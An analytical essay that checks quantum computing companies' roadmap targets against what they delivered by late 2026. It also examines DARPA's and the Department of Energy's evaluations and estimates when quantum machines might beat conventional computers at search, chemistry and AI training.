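IBM has published more dated targets than most of its rivals, so its record is easier to check. The table covers its 2020 roadmap, the 2022 extension and the current version.

| Set in | Target | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Eagle, 127 qubits | 2021 | Met |
| 2020 | Osprey, 433 qubits | 2022 | Met |
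| 2020 | Condor, 1,121 qubits | 2023 | Met |
| 2020 | Error correction and possible quantum advantage with Condor | 2023 | Not met on time |
| 2022 | Kookaburra, three linked processors with 4,158 qubits | 2025 | Missed |
| Current | Nighthawk, 7,500 gates on up to 360 qubits | 2026 | Due this month |
| Current | Kookaburra, one module with logical processing and memory | 2026 | Due this month |
| Current | First examples of quantum advantage | 2026 | IBM claimed a result of this kind in July |

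IBM met all three of its targets for qubits per chip. IEEE Spectrum's *An IBM Quantum Computer Will Soon Pass the 1,000-Qubit Mark* reports the delivery of Eagle and Osprey, and Condor followed in December 2023. This is an excellent record for a plan that required increasing the number of qubits per chip about 17-fold in three years.

But IBM (2020) had also called Condor "an inflection point" that would mark the company's ability to carry out error correction. It said Condor would be complex enough to explore potential quantum advantages, which it defined as problems a quantum computer solves more efficiently than the best supercomputers. Fortune (2020) reported that Condor could be IBM's first truly useful quantum computer for businesses. A few months later, IBM (2021) linked the 1,000-qubit mark to problems that conventional machines could not solve alone.

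Looking back, IBM (2024) made the more modest claim that by 2023 its machines could run circuits beyond the reach of "brute-force" conventional computing, and that it could "begin thinking about implementing error correction". A brute-force simulation tracks every amplitude. Programmers often have more efficient methods, so a conventional computer can still easily simulate some circuits that are beyond the reach of brute force. IBM's current roadmap puts the first examples of quantum advantage in 2026. In 2020 IBM had written only of "exploring" advantages, so it can deny having missed a target.

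IBM changed its Kookaburra target more openly. According to insideHPC's *IBM Quantum Promises 4,000-Qubit Processor in 2025, Envisions ‘Quantum-Centric Supercomputing’* (2022), IBM planned to link three 1,386-qubit processors in 2025. No such machine appeared, and Gershteyn and Alber put the largest machines of 2026 at 1,000 to 1,200 qubits. IBM instead used the name Kookaburra for a single module that combines a logical processing unit with a quantum memory.

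In 2024 IBM began to set targets for the number of gates its machines could run, as well as the number of qubits. Its Nighthawk machine has at most 360 qubits in 2026, fewer than the Osprey chip of 2022. The plan for 2028 is 1,080, still slightly fewer than Condor had in 2023. Adding gate targets was sensible, because extra qubits are of little use if the gates fail too often. But readers can't compare the new targets with the old ones.

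The roadmap summary on IBM's website sets targets for the number of gates but gives no standard for how accurate the answer must be, so a machine could run 7,500 gates and return something close to noise. At one error per thousand gates, a run of 7,500 gates would finish without an error about once in 1,800 attempts, and a run of 15,000 gates, the target for 2028, about once in three million. Better gates and repeated runs would help.

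In October IBM (2026) said its work on fault tolerance had "remained on course" and that it had demonstrated core hardware components. IBM didn't say whether it had completed the Kookaburra module or reached 7,500 gates. Its best evidence for quantum advantage is the July computation with the University of Chicago, but that is the company's own claim.

If that claim holds, IBM reached quantum advantage nearly six years after the 2020 roadmap, instead of the three it had planned. ARDA's ten-year goal took about 22 years, so both took roughly twice as long as planned. In 2025, IBM published a plan to deliver Starling, its first fault-tolerant machine, in 2029. If its new machines also take twice as long as planned, Starling would arrive in about 2033 and its successor, Blue Jay, which IBM lists for 2033 or later, in about 2041. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, and engineers are starting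 from better components this time, but the calculation gives a reasonable idea of how late the machines could be.

### Targets at other companies

IonQ, which builds trapped-ion machines, set out a roadmap in 2020 that aimed for "broad quantum advantage" by 2025 (Swayne, 2025, *Quantum Computing Roadmaps*). IonQ missed that target. In October 2026, Globes (2026) cited an analyst who described IonQ's newest machine, Superion 256, as a contender to be the first to reach a commercial advantage, which implies that IonQ had not yet reached one.

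Pasqal, a French company that uses neutral atoms, planned a 10,000-qubit machine with logical qubits for 2026. That is about eight times as many qubits as the largest machines Gershteyn and Alber list have, so Pasqal will almost certainly miss the date. Oxford Ionics planned a device with more than 10,000 qubits for 2027. IonQ has since bought the company and is taking orders for its 256-qubit machine for delivery in 2027.

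Google leaves some of its roadmap dates open, so it can't miss them. *Google Quantum AI's Quest for Error-Corrected Quantum Computers* (2024) gives "2025+" as the date for the next stage, a long-lived logical qubit made of about 1,000 physical ones, with an error rate of one in a million. Google's best published logical qubit still fails nearly 800 times as often.

Google's older forecasts were bolder. Fortune reported that Hartmut Neven, who leads Google's quantum work, believed in 2020 that the company was on track to build a million-qubit machine by 2030. Google's Willow chip has 105 qubits. Reaching a million by the end of 2030 would take about 13 doublings in four years, or one every three and a half months. Linking many chips could be faster than enlarging one, but Google has shown nothing close to that scale.

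### Why so many dates fall in 2029

| Who | Target | Date |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, Starling | 200 logical qubits, 100 million gates | 2029 |
| Google | A useful error-corrected computer | 2029 |
| Quantinuum | A universal fault-tolerant computer | 2029 |
| IBM, Blue Jay | 2,000 logical qubits, a billion gates | 2033 or later |

Swayne takes the agreement among companies as a sign that the industry believes its dates are feasible, but it could also be a result of competition. A company that announces 2033 while its rivals announce 2029 risks losing customers and investors to them, even if 2033 is the more honest estimate. Quantinuum's target was 2030 in September 2024 and is now 2029. The company has better reasons than most for an earlier date because its Helios machine corrects errors well, but the change also matched its competitors' target.

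Only IBM's target is precise enough to check easily. Running 100 million gates requires an error rate of about one in 100 million, and logical operations on Helios fail about 7,000 times as often. Bennink and colleagues expect the best machine from any company in 2029 to have 60 to 200 logical qubits and run 100,000 to 10 million hard gates. Starling is at the top of that range for qubits. If IBM's 100 million gates are all hard ones, Starling would run ten times as many as the top of the range, but if the figure includes easy gates, it could fit.

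Neither of IBM's machines could run Gidney's 2025 design for breaking RSA-2048. Starling has too few logical qubits. Blue Jay has enough, but the design needs more than six times as many gates as Blue Jay is planned to run.

### Jensen Huang's forecast

The best-known recent pessimistic forecast came from Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells most of the processors used for AI. In January 2025 he told financial analysts that 15 years would probably be early for "very useful" quantum computers, 30 would probably be late, and many people would believe 20. That puts the range at 2040 to 2055, with 2041 near the early end. Shares in the quantum computing companies IonQ, Rigetti and D-Wave each fell by more than a third the next day.

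In March Huang invited quantum executives on stage at Nvidia's annual conference and admitted that he had been wrong. By June he was saying that quantum computing was reaching an inflection point. Unlike his January forecast, which included dates and can be scored at least roughly, the June statement included neither a date nor a test, so his change of tone is weak evidence about when the machines will arrive.

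Huang's company, Nvidia, could gain from either slow or fast progress in quantum computing. Its processors compete with quantum computers for some scientific simulations, so it benefits if useful quantum computers take a long time to arrive. But a fault-tolerant quantum computer also needs a powerful conventional computer to decode its errors, and Nvidia could supply the hardware for every large one. Bennink and colleagues estimate that the decoding needs up to 50 petaflops, or 50 million billion calculations a second. IonQ is also installing a Superion 256 at Nvidia's research centre.

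The people who contradicted him had more at stake. D-Wave's chief executive, Alan Baratz, said the same month that his company's technology was already delivering value. D-Wave sells quantum annealers, specialised machines for optimisation problems, and according to Globes its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $3.1 million. Its order backlog has grown quickly, to $35.5 million, but investors valued the company at about $6.7 billion, roughly 540 years of sales at the second-quarter rate. With so little revenue, the share price depends almost entirely on forecasts, so executives who own shares have a strong reason to make optimistic ones.

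Investors had become harder to persuade by 2026. Between January and September, D-Wave's shares fell by about 37% and Rigetti's by 29%. One analyst said that a technological roadmap was "no longer sufficient on its own" and that investors wanted evidence of commercial use.

### DARPA's test

DARPA's Quantum Benchmarking Initiative has the best access to evidence of this kind. DARPA (2025) says the initiative aims to find out whether anyone can build a useful quantum computer much faster than conventional predictions suggest. The initiative began in July 2024 and is evaluating whether any approach can reach utility scale by 2033.

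The programme has three stages. In Stage A, a company has six months and up to $1 million to describe a complete machine that it could plausibly build in the near term. In Stage B, it has a year and up to $15 million to write a detailed development plan that lists the risks and the prototypes needed to reduce them. In Stage C, which provides up to $300 million, a government team tests whether the company can build the machine as designed and whether it works as intended. Joe Altepeter, who then ran the programme, told Data Center Dynamics that this team would examine components, subsystems and algorithms as the work proceeded.

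The programme's page on DARPA's website lists 15 companies with active contracts on 8 October 2026.

| Stage | Companies and their hardware |
|---|---|
| C | Atom Computing (neutral atoms), Diraq (electron spins in silicon), IBM (superconducting circuits), IonQ (trapped ions), Microsoft (topological qubits), PsiQuantum (light) |
| B | Nord Quantique (superconducting circuits), Photonic (silicon spins linked by light), Quantinuum (trapped ions), Quantum Motion (silicon spins), QuEra (neutral atoms), Silicon Quantum Computing (atoms placed in silicon), Xanadu (light) |
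| A | Google (superconducting circuits), Quandela (spins and light) |

The stages in this table do not rank the companies, which joined at different times. Google, whose Willow experiment convinced many physicists that error correction works, is in Stage A, and Quantinuum, which has the best published logical qubit, is in Stage B. Microsoft and PsiQuantum reached the last stage through an earlier pilot programme, according to Chicago Quantum Exchange's *CQE partners Microsoft and PsiQuantum advance to final phase*. Microsoft's topological qubits are meant to resist errors in the hardware itself, but Swayne describes them as unproven at scale.

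DARPA's public estimates have become more optimistic. In March 2026 Micah Stoutimore, who now manages the programme, said it "now seems likely" that someone would build a utility-scale machine by 2033, though it was unclear who (Collins, 2026, *DARPA Launches New QBI Solicitation to Evaluate Utility-Scale Quantum Computing Concepts*). In October, as four companies joined Stage C, he said "we increasingly expect" this (Stanciuc, 2026, *DARPA picks 4 more teams to prove a useful quantum computer*). On its own page, DARPA calls success by at least one company "more likely than not", but adds that perhaps none will demonstrate a path to a useful machine.

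These two statements are consistent because, with enough companies, DARPA can expect each one to fail and still think that at least one will probably succeed. DARPA says that the obstacles differ from one technology and one company to another, so one company's failure doesn't imply that the others will fail. If each of the six companies in Stage C had an independent 11% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.89⁶, or about 50%. With all 15 companies, a chance of less than 5% each would give the same result.

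The weak point is the assumption that the companies' chances are independent. Some obstacles affect all of them, such as a shortage of money or of calculations worth paying for. If nobody finds enough valuable problems for the machines to solve, all 15 will miss DARPA's standard, however good their hardware is. The more obstacles the companies share, the closer the chance that at least one succeeds falls to the best single company's chance.

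### What an audit can show

The Global Risk Institute asks experts for a date, and their answers rest mostly on public results. DARPA's examiners can also see private results. IonQ, for example, says that it shared data from prototype hardware during Stages A and B. Examiners can also investigate a specific question, such as whether a decoder keeps pace with the machine, by paying the company to build the part, while a survey respondent who doubts the decoder can only choose a lower probability.

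Audits also produce results before the deadline. IonQ's Stage C agreement runs through 2029 and covers several generations of its machines. If the companies' plans have a serious flaw, DARPA should find it years before 2033 and can lower its estimate.

DARPA says that it will pass its findings to other parts of the government, but the public gets only a list of companies and an occasional sentence about the odds. Even the list is hard to interpret, because a company that has finished one stage disappears from it until DARPA awards the next contract. Rigetti, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Oxford Ionics began Stage A in 2025 but were not among the 11 companies that reached Stage B that November (Smith, 2025, *DARPA Advances 11 Companies to Next Quantum Benchmarking Initiative Phase*). Oxford Ionics had become part of IonQ, which did advance. For the others, the list doesn't distinguish a failed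 design from a withdrawal or a delay.

The companies present each promotion as an endorsement, though so far they have passed mainly a review of their plans. IBM said that reaching Stage C "validates the strength" of its approach, and IonQ called it a significant vote of confidence. Hardware tests begin in Stage C, and IonQ's later payments depend on future budgets and further decisions by DARPA.

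The examiners aren't entirely disinterested either. If DARPA concluded in 2026 that nobody could succeed, it would have little reason to continue the programme, and Stoutimore runs the programme whose prospects he describes. DARPA also affects the outcome, since six companies could receive up to $1.8 billion between them in Stage C. Some of that money will go towards solving problems that would otherwise have stopped a company, which makes success more likely. DARPA's estimate therefore partly reflects its own plans.

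Still, DARPA's judgement should count for more than any company's roadmap, because DARPA has no machine to sell and can see the weaknesses of many rival designs. It would count for even more if DARPA published a probability and the technical findings behind it.

### A government prize for 100 logical qubits

The US Department of Energy announced a nearer and more public test in 2026, a $215 million initiative described in FedScoop's *Energy competition aims to ‘maximize’ US chances in quantum race*. Applicants can win up to $1.5 million each for early milestones. Those that then demonstrate a machine with at least 100 logical qubits share a pool of $100 million, with bonuses for reaching 150 and 200. Another $45 million is for a laboratory to test the machines, whatever hardware they use.

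Darío Gil, the department's undersecretary for science, said that about 100 logical qubits were possible as early as 2028. Officials want machines that do meaningful scientific calculations, not, as one put it, "a bunch of qubits that can't do much". That condition matters because laboratories already advertise dozens of logical qubits with very weak protection against errors.

Unlike DARPA, the department pays most of the money for a result, not a plan. A prize can't show in advance whether a design will work, but outsiders can judge its outcome more easily because a company will either have met the conditions by the end of 2028 or not.

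The November 2026 blueprint by Bennink and colleagues, from the department's own laboratories, makes the date look ambitious. They recommend deploying a machine with at least 100 logical qubits and 10,000 to 100,000 hard operations by 2028, but they project only 25 to 100 logical qubits for that year. The prize's minimum of 100 is therefore at the top of the projected range, and its bonus levels of 150 and 200 fall in the range for 2029. They also write that such machines "may become available at the end of this decade", a more cautious date than the one they recommend planning for.

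The laboratories based the projection on company roadmaps as well as their own knowledge of algorithms, and they describe the result as consistent with those roadmaps. The appearance of the same date in IBM's plans and the government's blueprint is therefore weaker evidence than two independent forecasts would be. The laboratories also want the government to buy these machines for them, which gives them some reason to be optimistic.

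For 2031–33 they expect 1,000 to 2,000 logical qubits and at least a billion hard operations, which they say will probably take at least 100,000 high-quality physical qubits. At the growth rates that Gershteyn and Alber assume, the largest superconducting chip would reach 100,000 physical qubits between 2033 and 2043, so only the fastest rates would meet the 2033 deadline. The calculation doesn't account for qubit quality.

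Most of the roadmaps depend on faster growth than single chips have achieved, which linking modules could provide. The prize competition will give an early sign of progress. If the best machine at the end of 2028 has fewer than 25 well-protected logical qubits, it will be below the laboratories' range. The laboratories' dates in the early 2030s, DARPA's 2033 date and the companies' own targets should then all move later, because they depend on much of the same progress.

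## What a working quantum computer would be useful for

The machines on these roadmaps would be universal in the mathematical sense, but conventional computers would still do most work faster and far more cheaply. Meeting DARPA's standard of utility therefore requires finding the right problems as well as building the hardware. Apart from code-breaking, the best-supported use is calculating the behaviour of molecules and materials. The case for optimisation, search and AI training is much weaker, largely because error-corrected quantum operations are slow.

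### Exponential and quadratic speed-ups

A quantum speed-up is a difference in how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. Suppose a conventional method needs 2ⁿ steps for a problem of size n, and a quantum method needs n³, which is an exponential speed-up. At n = 10 the two take about the same number of steps, 1,024 and 1,000. At n = 50 the conventional method takes about a million billion steps and the quantum method takes 125,000, so the quantum machine would finish first even if each of its steps took a billion times as long.

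A quadratic speed-up, such as the one for search, reduces the number of steps to its square root. If the conventional method takes a trillion steps, the quantum method takes a million, so a quantum machine whose steps are a million times slower saves no time.

Nobody has proved that the exponential speed-ups are real. Camps, Rrapaj and colleagues (2025) explain in *Quantum Computing Technology Roadmaps and Capability Assessment for Scientific Computing* that researchers can compare a quantum method only with the best known conventional one, and somebody may later find a better conventional method. They consider the evidence strongest for Shor's factoring algorithm. Researchers also expect exponential gains in simulating quantum systems, but mostly smaller ones in search and optimisation. *Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (2023) cites a proof that an algorithm which only tests candidate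 answers, without using the problem's structure, can gain at most a fourth-power speed-up.

### Where a quadratic speed-up breaks even

Babbush, McClean and colleagues (2020), in *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*, worked out how large a problem must be before a quadratic speed-up pays off. They all worked on Google's quantum team. If the quantum machine needs M steps and the conventional one M², the running times are:

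Quantum time = M × t_Q

Conventional time = M² × t_C ÷ S

Here t_Q and t_C are the times for one quantum step and one conventional step, and S is the number of processors that share the conventional work. The quantum and conventional computations take the same total time when M = S × t_Q ÷ t_C.

Suppose each step tests one candidate answer and takes only 100 Toffoli gates, fewer than any interesting test is likely to need. In a surface code of distance 30, one Toffoli gate takes about 165 rounds of error checks at a microsecond each, or roughly 170 microseconds, so a quantum test takes 17 milliseconds. A 3 GHz processor does the same test in 33 nanoseconds, about 515,000 times faster, if it needs one clock cycle for each Toffoli gate.

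The quantum machine breaks even with one conventional processor after 515,000 tests, which take 2.4 hours. The conventional processor would have made about 265 billion tests in that time, so the quantum machine is slower on any smaller problem. But a search is easy to divide among conventional processors. With 3,000 of them, the break-even point rises to 1.5 billion quantum tests and 304 days, which Babbush and colleagues round to a year. The comparison is fair because the quantum machine would probably need thousands of processors just to decode its errors.

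They also examined a real algorithm, a quantum version of simulated annealing, which searches for good solutions by making random changes and accepting bad ones less and less often. A quantum step takes 440 milliseconds and a conventional one 7 nanoseconds. The table applies the break-even formula to both examples and to larger speed-ups with the same step times.

| Speed-up | 100-gate test, 1 processor | 100-gate test, 3,000 processors | Annealing, 1 processor | Annealing, 3,000 processors |
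|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 2.4 hours | 304 days | 320 days | 2,600 years |
| Cubic | 12 seconds | 11 minutes | 58 minutes | 2.2 days |
| Quartic | 1.4 seconds | 20 seconds | 3 minutes | 42 minutes |

Faster hardware would help a good deal, because the break-even time for a quadratic speed-up grows with the square of t_Q. Gates ten times as fast would cut a break-even time of 304 days to three days, but one of 2,600 years only to 26 years. Babbush and colleagues expected ion machines to be about 100 times slower than superconducting ones, which multiplies the break-even time by 10,000. Even against one processor, it would rise from 2.4 hours to 2.8 years.

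Estimates of quantum computers' advantage on particular optimisation problems vary widely. *Threshold for Fault-tolerant Quantum Advantage with the Quantum Approximate Optimization Algorithm* (2025) reports that a quantum computer could beat the best conventional programs within a few hours on a logic puzzle with 179 yes-or-no variables, even if those programs ran on many processors. The machine would need 73.91 million physical qubits, about 80 times as many as Gidney's 2025 design for breaking RSA-2048. For a related family of puzzles, *Assessing fault-tolerant quantum advantage for $k$-SAT with structure* (2024) found a break-even time of a few hours for one algorithm on very optimistic assumptions, but longer than the age of the universe for a more practical one.

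Eisert and Preskill expect the quadratic speed-up for search to be valuable only after many decades, if at all. Optimisation may still benefit from better algorithms. One recent algorithm, decoded quantum interferometry, beats every known conventional method on one problem related to fitting curves to data, but it seems to give no advantage on optimisation problems without special structure, and its practical uses are unclear.

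### Chemistry, and when quantum methods become cheaper

Chemistry suits quantum computers because the equation that governs electrons is known, but the computation needed to solve it exactly grows exponentially with the number of electrons. The usual example is FeMoco, a cluster of iron, molybdenum, sulphur and carbon that helps bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. Understanding it might lead to a cheaper way of making fertiliser. Chemists already have approximate methods that are good enough for most molecules. The difficult cases are "strongly correlated" molecules, in which each electron's behaviour depends closely on that of the others. Eisert and Preskill describe these as a relatively small part of chemistry.

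Gundlach, Sharkey and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry?*, estimated when quantum computers would overtake each of these methods. They compared machines of equal cost, not equal size. At cloud prices, a superconducting quantum computer cost about $1.30 a second and an Nvidia H100 processor about $0.001. One dollar bought about 10¹⁸ conventional operations or, after error correction, about 10⁵ quantum ones, which put the quantum computer at a disadvantage of about 10¹³ to one.

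The size of the calculation, N, is the number of mathematical functions used to describe where the electrons can be. Gundlach and colleagues mainly assume that the computation a quantum method needs grows as N³, while that of an accurate conventional method may grow as N⁶. The quantum computer has the advantage when 10¹³ × N³ is less than N⁶, so N must exceed about 21,500, or about 1,300 atoms at the 16.8 functions per atom they calculate for FeMoco. The third column of the table applies the same calculation to the other methods. The calculation leaves out the extra quantum computation needed for a precise answer, so the true thresholds are higher.

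| Conventional method, from least to most accurate | Growth in cost | Break-even N today | First year of advantage, main estimate | If the quantum cost grows only as N² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density functional theory | N³ | None | Never | After 2050 |
| Hartree–Fock | N⁴ | 10 trillion | After 2050 | 2044 |
| Second-order perturbation theory | N⁵ | 3.2 million | After 2050 | 2038 |
| Coupled cluster | N⁶ | 21,500 | 2044 | 2036 |
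| Coupled cluster with approximate triples | N⁷ | 1,800 | 2036 | 2034 |
| Full configuration interaction | 4ᴺ | 29 | 2032 | 2031 |

(Density functional theory is often more accurate than Hartree–Fock in practice, but it is the cheapest method in the table.)

To estimate the years, Gundlach and colleagues assumed that the number of qubits would follow IBM's roadmap and that conventional computing would improve by 40% a year. They also required the quantum calculation to finish within a month. In their main estimate, a quantum computer would be worth using in place of only two of the six methods by 2041, and only for some problem sizes.

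They expect the first industrial uses in the early 2030s but think quantum computers are unlikely to replace most chemistry calculations. There is little evidence for the early date. The only method they expect quantum computers to overtake by then is full configuration interaction, which industry hardly uses because it takes so much computation. The largest such calculation by 2024 was for propane, a molecule of 11 atoms. They expect quantum computers to overtake the first commercially important method in 2036. That method is coupled cluster with approximate triples, which chemists call the "gold standard".

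Changing the assumptions affects some dates much more than others. With a tenth as many logical qubits, the date for full configuration interaction is 2029. If the quantum algorithm needs ten times as many steps, the date for ordinary coupled cluster moves from 2044 to after 2050, but the 2036 date doesn't change. If conventional programs become a thousand times faster, the 2036 date moves to 2039.

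The years also depend on IBM's schedule. If the hardware took twice as long from 2025 as scheduled, 2032 would become 2039 and 2036 would become 2047. The quantum algorithm also needs a good initial guess at the electrons' state. If the guess has only a 1% overlap with the right answer, the machine has to repeat the calculation about 100 times. Good guesses are hardest to make for strongly correlated molecules, where a quantum computer would be most valuable.

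### A supercomputer centre's workload

NERSC, the US Department of Energy's main supercomputer centre for science, has more than 12,000 users. Camps and colleagues, who work there, calculated how its computing time is divided. Density functional theory takes more than 30%, nuclear and high-energy physics more than 18%, and other quantum chemistry 2.6%. Camps and colleagues concluded that at least half of the centre's work involves problems that quantum computers could help with.

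They then collected more than 140 published estimates of the qubits and gates needed to solve problems in these fields that conventional computers can't. Materials science needs the least, starting at about 100 logical qubits and a million gates, because many of its models consist of interacting magnetic spins that map directly onto qubits. Chemistry starts at about 1,000 qubits and 100 million gates. High-energy physics needs the most. These requirements are falling. For FeMoco, better algorithms have cut the number of gates about a thousandfold and the number of qubits fivefold.

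Camps and colleagues compared these needs with the roadmaps of ten companies and found that the two would overlap between 2030 and 2035. They took the companies' targets largely at face value, and the record of such targets suggests the overlap will come later.

A machine that can run a calculation may still take too long to finish it. The running time is the number of gates times the number of repetitions, divided by the number of gates the machine performs each second. The table applies this formula to the six examples Camps and colleagues chose.

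| Calculation | Gates per run | Runs | 1,000 gates a second | 1 million a second | 1 billion a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material at rest | 10⁶ | 10 | 2.8 hours | 10 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
| Material changing over time | 10⁶ | 1,000 | 12 days | 17 minutes | 1 second |
| Molecule at rest | 10⁹ | 10 | 116 days | 2.8 hours | 10 seconds |
| Large molecule at rest | 10¹¹ | 10 | 32 years | 12 days | 17 minutes |
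| High-energy physics | 10¹² | 10 | 317 years | 116 days | 2.8 hours |
| Molecules changing over time | 10⁹ | 100,000 | 3,200 years | 3.2 years | 28 hours |

Camps and colleagues consider a week the practical limit for one job at their centre. They expect superconducting machines to run at 100,000 to 10 million gates a second, ion machines at 1,000 to 1 million, and neutral-atom machines at 10 to 100,000. At 100,000 gates a second, the highest speed Bennink and colleagues expect, the ordinary molecule would take more than a day and the large one 116 days.

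The claim that half of the workload could benefit doesn't mean that quantum computers would take over half of it. Most of the chemistry and materials share is density functional theory, which Gundlach and colleagues don't expect quantum computers to overtake before 2050. The more accurate methods that quantum computers would overtake first belong to the 2.6%. A quantum computer could provide accurate answers where density functional theory fails, or results that physicists can't get now, such as how nuclear particles behave over time. These would be new calculations, and most of the existing work would stay on conventional computers. Camps and colleagues accept that it is too early to know whether quantum computers will take on a large share of the work or remain a resource for specialized jobs.

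### A calculator for the year of advantage

Several of the same researchers have put this method into a public web tool, described in *Introducing the Quantum Economic Advantage Online Calculator* (Mejia, Gundlach and colleagues, 2025). The user chooses a problem, a company's roadmap, the number of physical qubits per logical qubit, the speed handicap and the rate at which each improves. The tool then plots two lines over time, one for the largest problem the quantum computer can hold and one for the smallest problem on which it beats conventional hardware of the same price. The lines cross in the year of "quantum economic advantage".

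| Roadmap | Advantage in search | Advantage in factoring | RSA-2048 broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 2030 | 2032 | 2034 |
| IonQ | 2030 | 2029 | 2033 |
| QuEra | 2025 | 2026 | 2028 |

Two of these dates have arrived, and no quantum computer has shown either advantage. Mejia and colleagues had warned that the roadmaps, especially QuEra's, were too optimistic. QuEra planned 100 logical qubits on at least 10,000 physical qubits for 2026, and the largest machines have just over a tenth as many physical qubits.

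The dates for search are also much less useful than they look. The tool assumes that IonQ's machine is about 300 million times slower per step than a conventional processor and that the same money buys 100 million processors. The break-even formula implies that the machine would win only on a search that takes about 58 million years, or 12 million with the improvements the tool assumes up to 2030. The tool gives 2030 as the advantage year because listing that many possibilities takes only about 110 logical qubits, which the roadmap provides by then. Mejia and colleagues caution that the advantage year is the first year of any advantage, whether or not the problem is of a useful size.

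Their dates for RSA-2048 are more meaningful. Changing the speeds hardly affects them, because conventional computers can't finish the job at all. The dates depend mainly on how soon a machine has enough qubits, so they are only as reliable as the roadmaps.

### From fault tolerance to practical advantage

Eisert and Preskill identify four gaps on the path to a useful machine, two of them in hardware. Engineers have to move from reducing errors statistically to correcting them, and then from protecting a few qubits to running long programs. The statistical approach should soon allow programs of 10,000 gates but can't go much further. Camps and colleagues calculate that, with one common method, doubling the length of a program takes about 3,000 times as many runs. A useful machine might need to run 1,000 logical qubits for 100 million steps, which Eisert and Preskill estimate would take about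 a million physical qubits.

The other two gaps would remain even if the hardware worked. One is between algorithms that might help and those that researchers can show will help. Many proposals for early machines use a conventional computer to adjust the settings of a quantum program, much as training adjusts the weights of a neural network. In large quantum programs, the slope that should guide these adjustments is often almost zero nearly everywhere. Simpler programs avoid this "barren plateau", but conventional computers can usually simulate them.

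The last gap is between interesting simulations and ones that clearly beat conventional methods. In 2023, IBM presented a 127-qubit simulation of a magnetic material as evidence of useful quantum computing, but two conventional methods soon matched it. Eisert and Preskill think simulating systems that change over time is a better prospect than simulating the resting states on which most chemistry estimates focus, because conventional methods do worse on changing systems. The running times above are consistent with that view for materials, but they are a problem for molecules, since the example in the table takes three years at a million gates a second.

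They expect the early uses to be scientific, first in materials physics, then in chemistry and finally in high-energy physics, and they find the economic value harder to predict. Camps and colleagues reach the same order from their resource estimates.

### Could the best uses be unforeseeable?

Eisert and Preskill are nevertheless optimistic, partly because of a letter that the mathematician John von Neumann wrote in 1945 about the electronic computer he was planning. He thought the uses nobody could predict were "likely to be the most important ones". They argue that if even he couldn't foresee what computers would do, nobody today can list the uses of quantum computers.

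Von Neumann was right about his own machine, but the comparison with quantum computers is weaker than it seems. The US Army paid for ENIAC, completed in 1945, to calculate the paths of artillery shells. It could do thousands of additions a second, so it was immediately faster than people at any arithmetic, and scientists, census offices and businesses already had plenty of arithmetic to do. A quantum computer returns only a short answer, and it is slower than a conventional computer at every operation, so a new user benefits only if somebody finds an algorithm that saves enough steps.

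The history of computing is also a favourable example. Nuclear explosives were as new as computers in 1945, but the civilian uses that Kahn and Wiener expected for them in mining and excavation never became normal practice. New technology often has unforeseen uses, but they may be minor.

The better argument is that people often discover methods by experiment. Neural networks work far better than theory can explain, and researchers learned this by training large ones. Quantum programmers have worked mostly with pen and paper because no machine has been good enough to test long programs. Camps and colleagues think new uses are very likely to emerge once there are better machines. Megaquop machines, expected around 2028–29, will be the first test of this. If researchers use them for several years without finding a use outside physics and chemistry, the argument from unknown uses will be much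 weaker.

### Neural networks as rivals and helpers

Quantum computers also have to compete with AI at simulating molecules and materials. Neural networks can learn the forces between atoms from examples and then predict them for new materials with a tiny fraction of the usual computation. One such model, eSEN, does well on a standard test of finding new materials. Gundlach and colleagues say such systems are already replacing detailed physical simulations and might replace many conventional and quantum methods. Their forecast leaves these systems out, so its dates may be too early.

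A network trained on density functional calculations tends to inherit their errors. Eisert and Preskill note that AI has little training data on strongly correlated materials, and they expect quantum computers to provide it. At the running times above, a machine that performs a million gates a second could produce about 3,000 accurate molecular energies a year. Calculating how strongly a drug binds to a protein can take millions of energies, so a network might learn from the quantum results and predict the rest. If that works, quantum computers will mainly supply training data, and a few machines could serve many users.

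AI is already helping to build the hardware. Quantinuum tested neural-network decoders on Helios, and a learning program tuned Google's Willow chip. There is less evidence that AI can find equivalent circuits with fewer hard gates. Google DeepMind's AlphaTensor-Quantum, introduced in 2024, searches for such circuits and beat earlier automatic methods on a set of standard arithmetic circuits. Those circuits are building blocks, so the results don't show how much a full chemistry calculation would gain. A system that cut the gates for such a calculation tenfold would also cut its running time tenfold, and could bring some of the dates forward by years.

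### Would quantum computers speed up AI training?

Researchers hope that quantum computers could in turn help deep learning. Training a neural network consists mostly of operations on large tables of numbers, and the amplitudes of 40 qubits could represent a trillion numbers. One quantum algorithm also solves certain systems of linear equations exponentially faster than known conventional methods. *A Realistic End-to-End Runtime Crossover Estimation for Quantum-Enhanced Training* (2026) cites a proposal by Liu and colleagues to use this type of algorithm for some steps of training. Eisert and Preskill also see signs that quantum algorithms could speed up the training of some networks on realistic data.

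The most serious objection is the time it takes to get data in and out. Loading a trillion unstructured numbers one at a time, at 100,000 steps a second, would take 116 days before any calculation began. At the end, the machine returns at most one bit per qubit, while training has to update billions of weights. Reading out all the amplitudes takes so many repetitions that it can cancel the speed-up. The algorithm for linear equations also works well only if most of the numbers in the equations are zero and small errors in them don't change the solution much.

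Better conventional algorithms have also removed some of the claimed advantages. In one case, researchers proposed a quantum method for certain learning tasks, and others then found a conventional algorithm that does the same job efficiently by sampling the data cleverly. Eisert and Preskill add that real training data are noisy and have little obvious structure, while quantum algorithms do best on highly structured problems. Researchers have proved that quantum computers would have an advantage on some learning tasks, but they designed those tasks to show such an advantage.

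Learning from quantum experiments is a more promising case. Gundlach and colleagues point to a theoretical result that a quantum computer can learn from such experiments exponentially more efficiently than a conventional neural network. The quantum computer can process the quantum states directly, without turning them into ordinary numbers, so there is no large dataset to load. The likely users are physicists and chemists, who would also use the machine for simulation.
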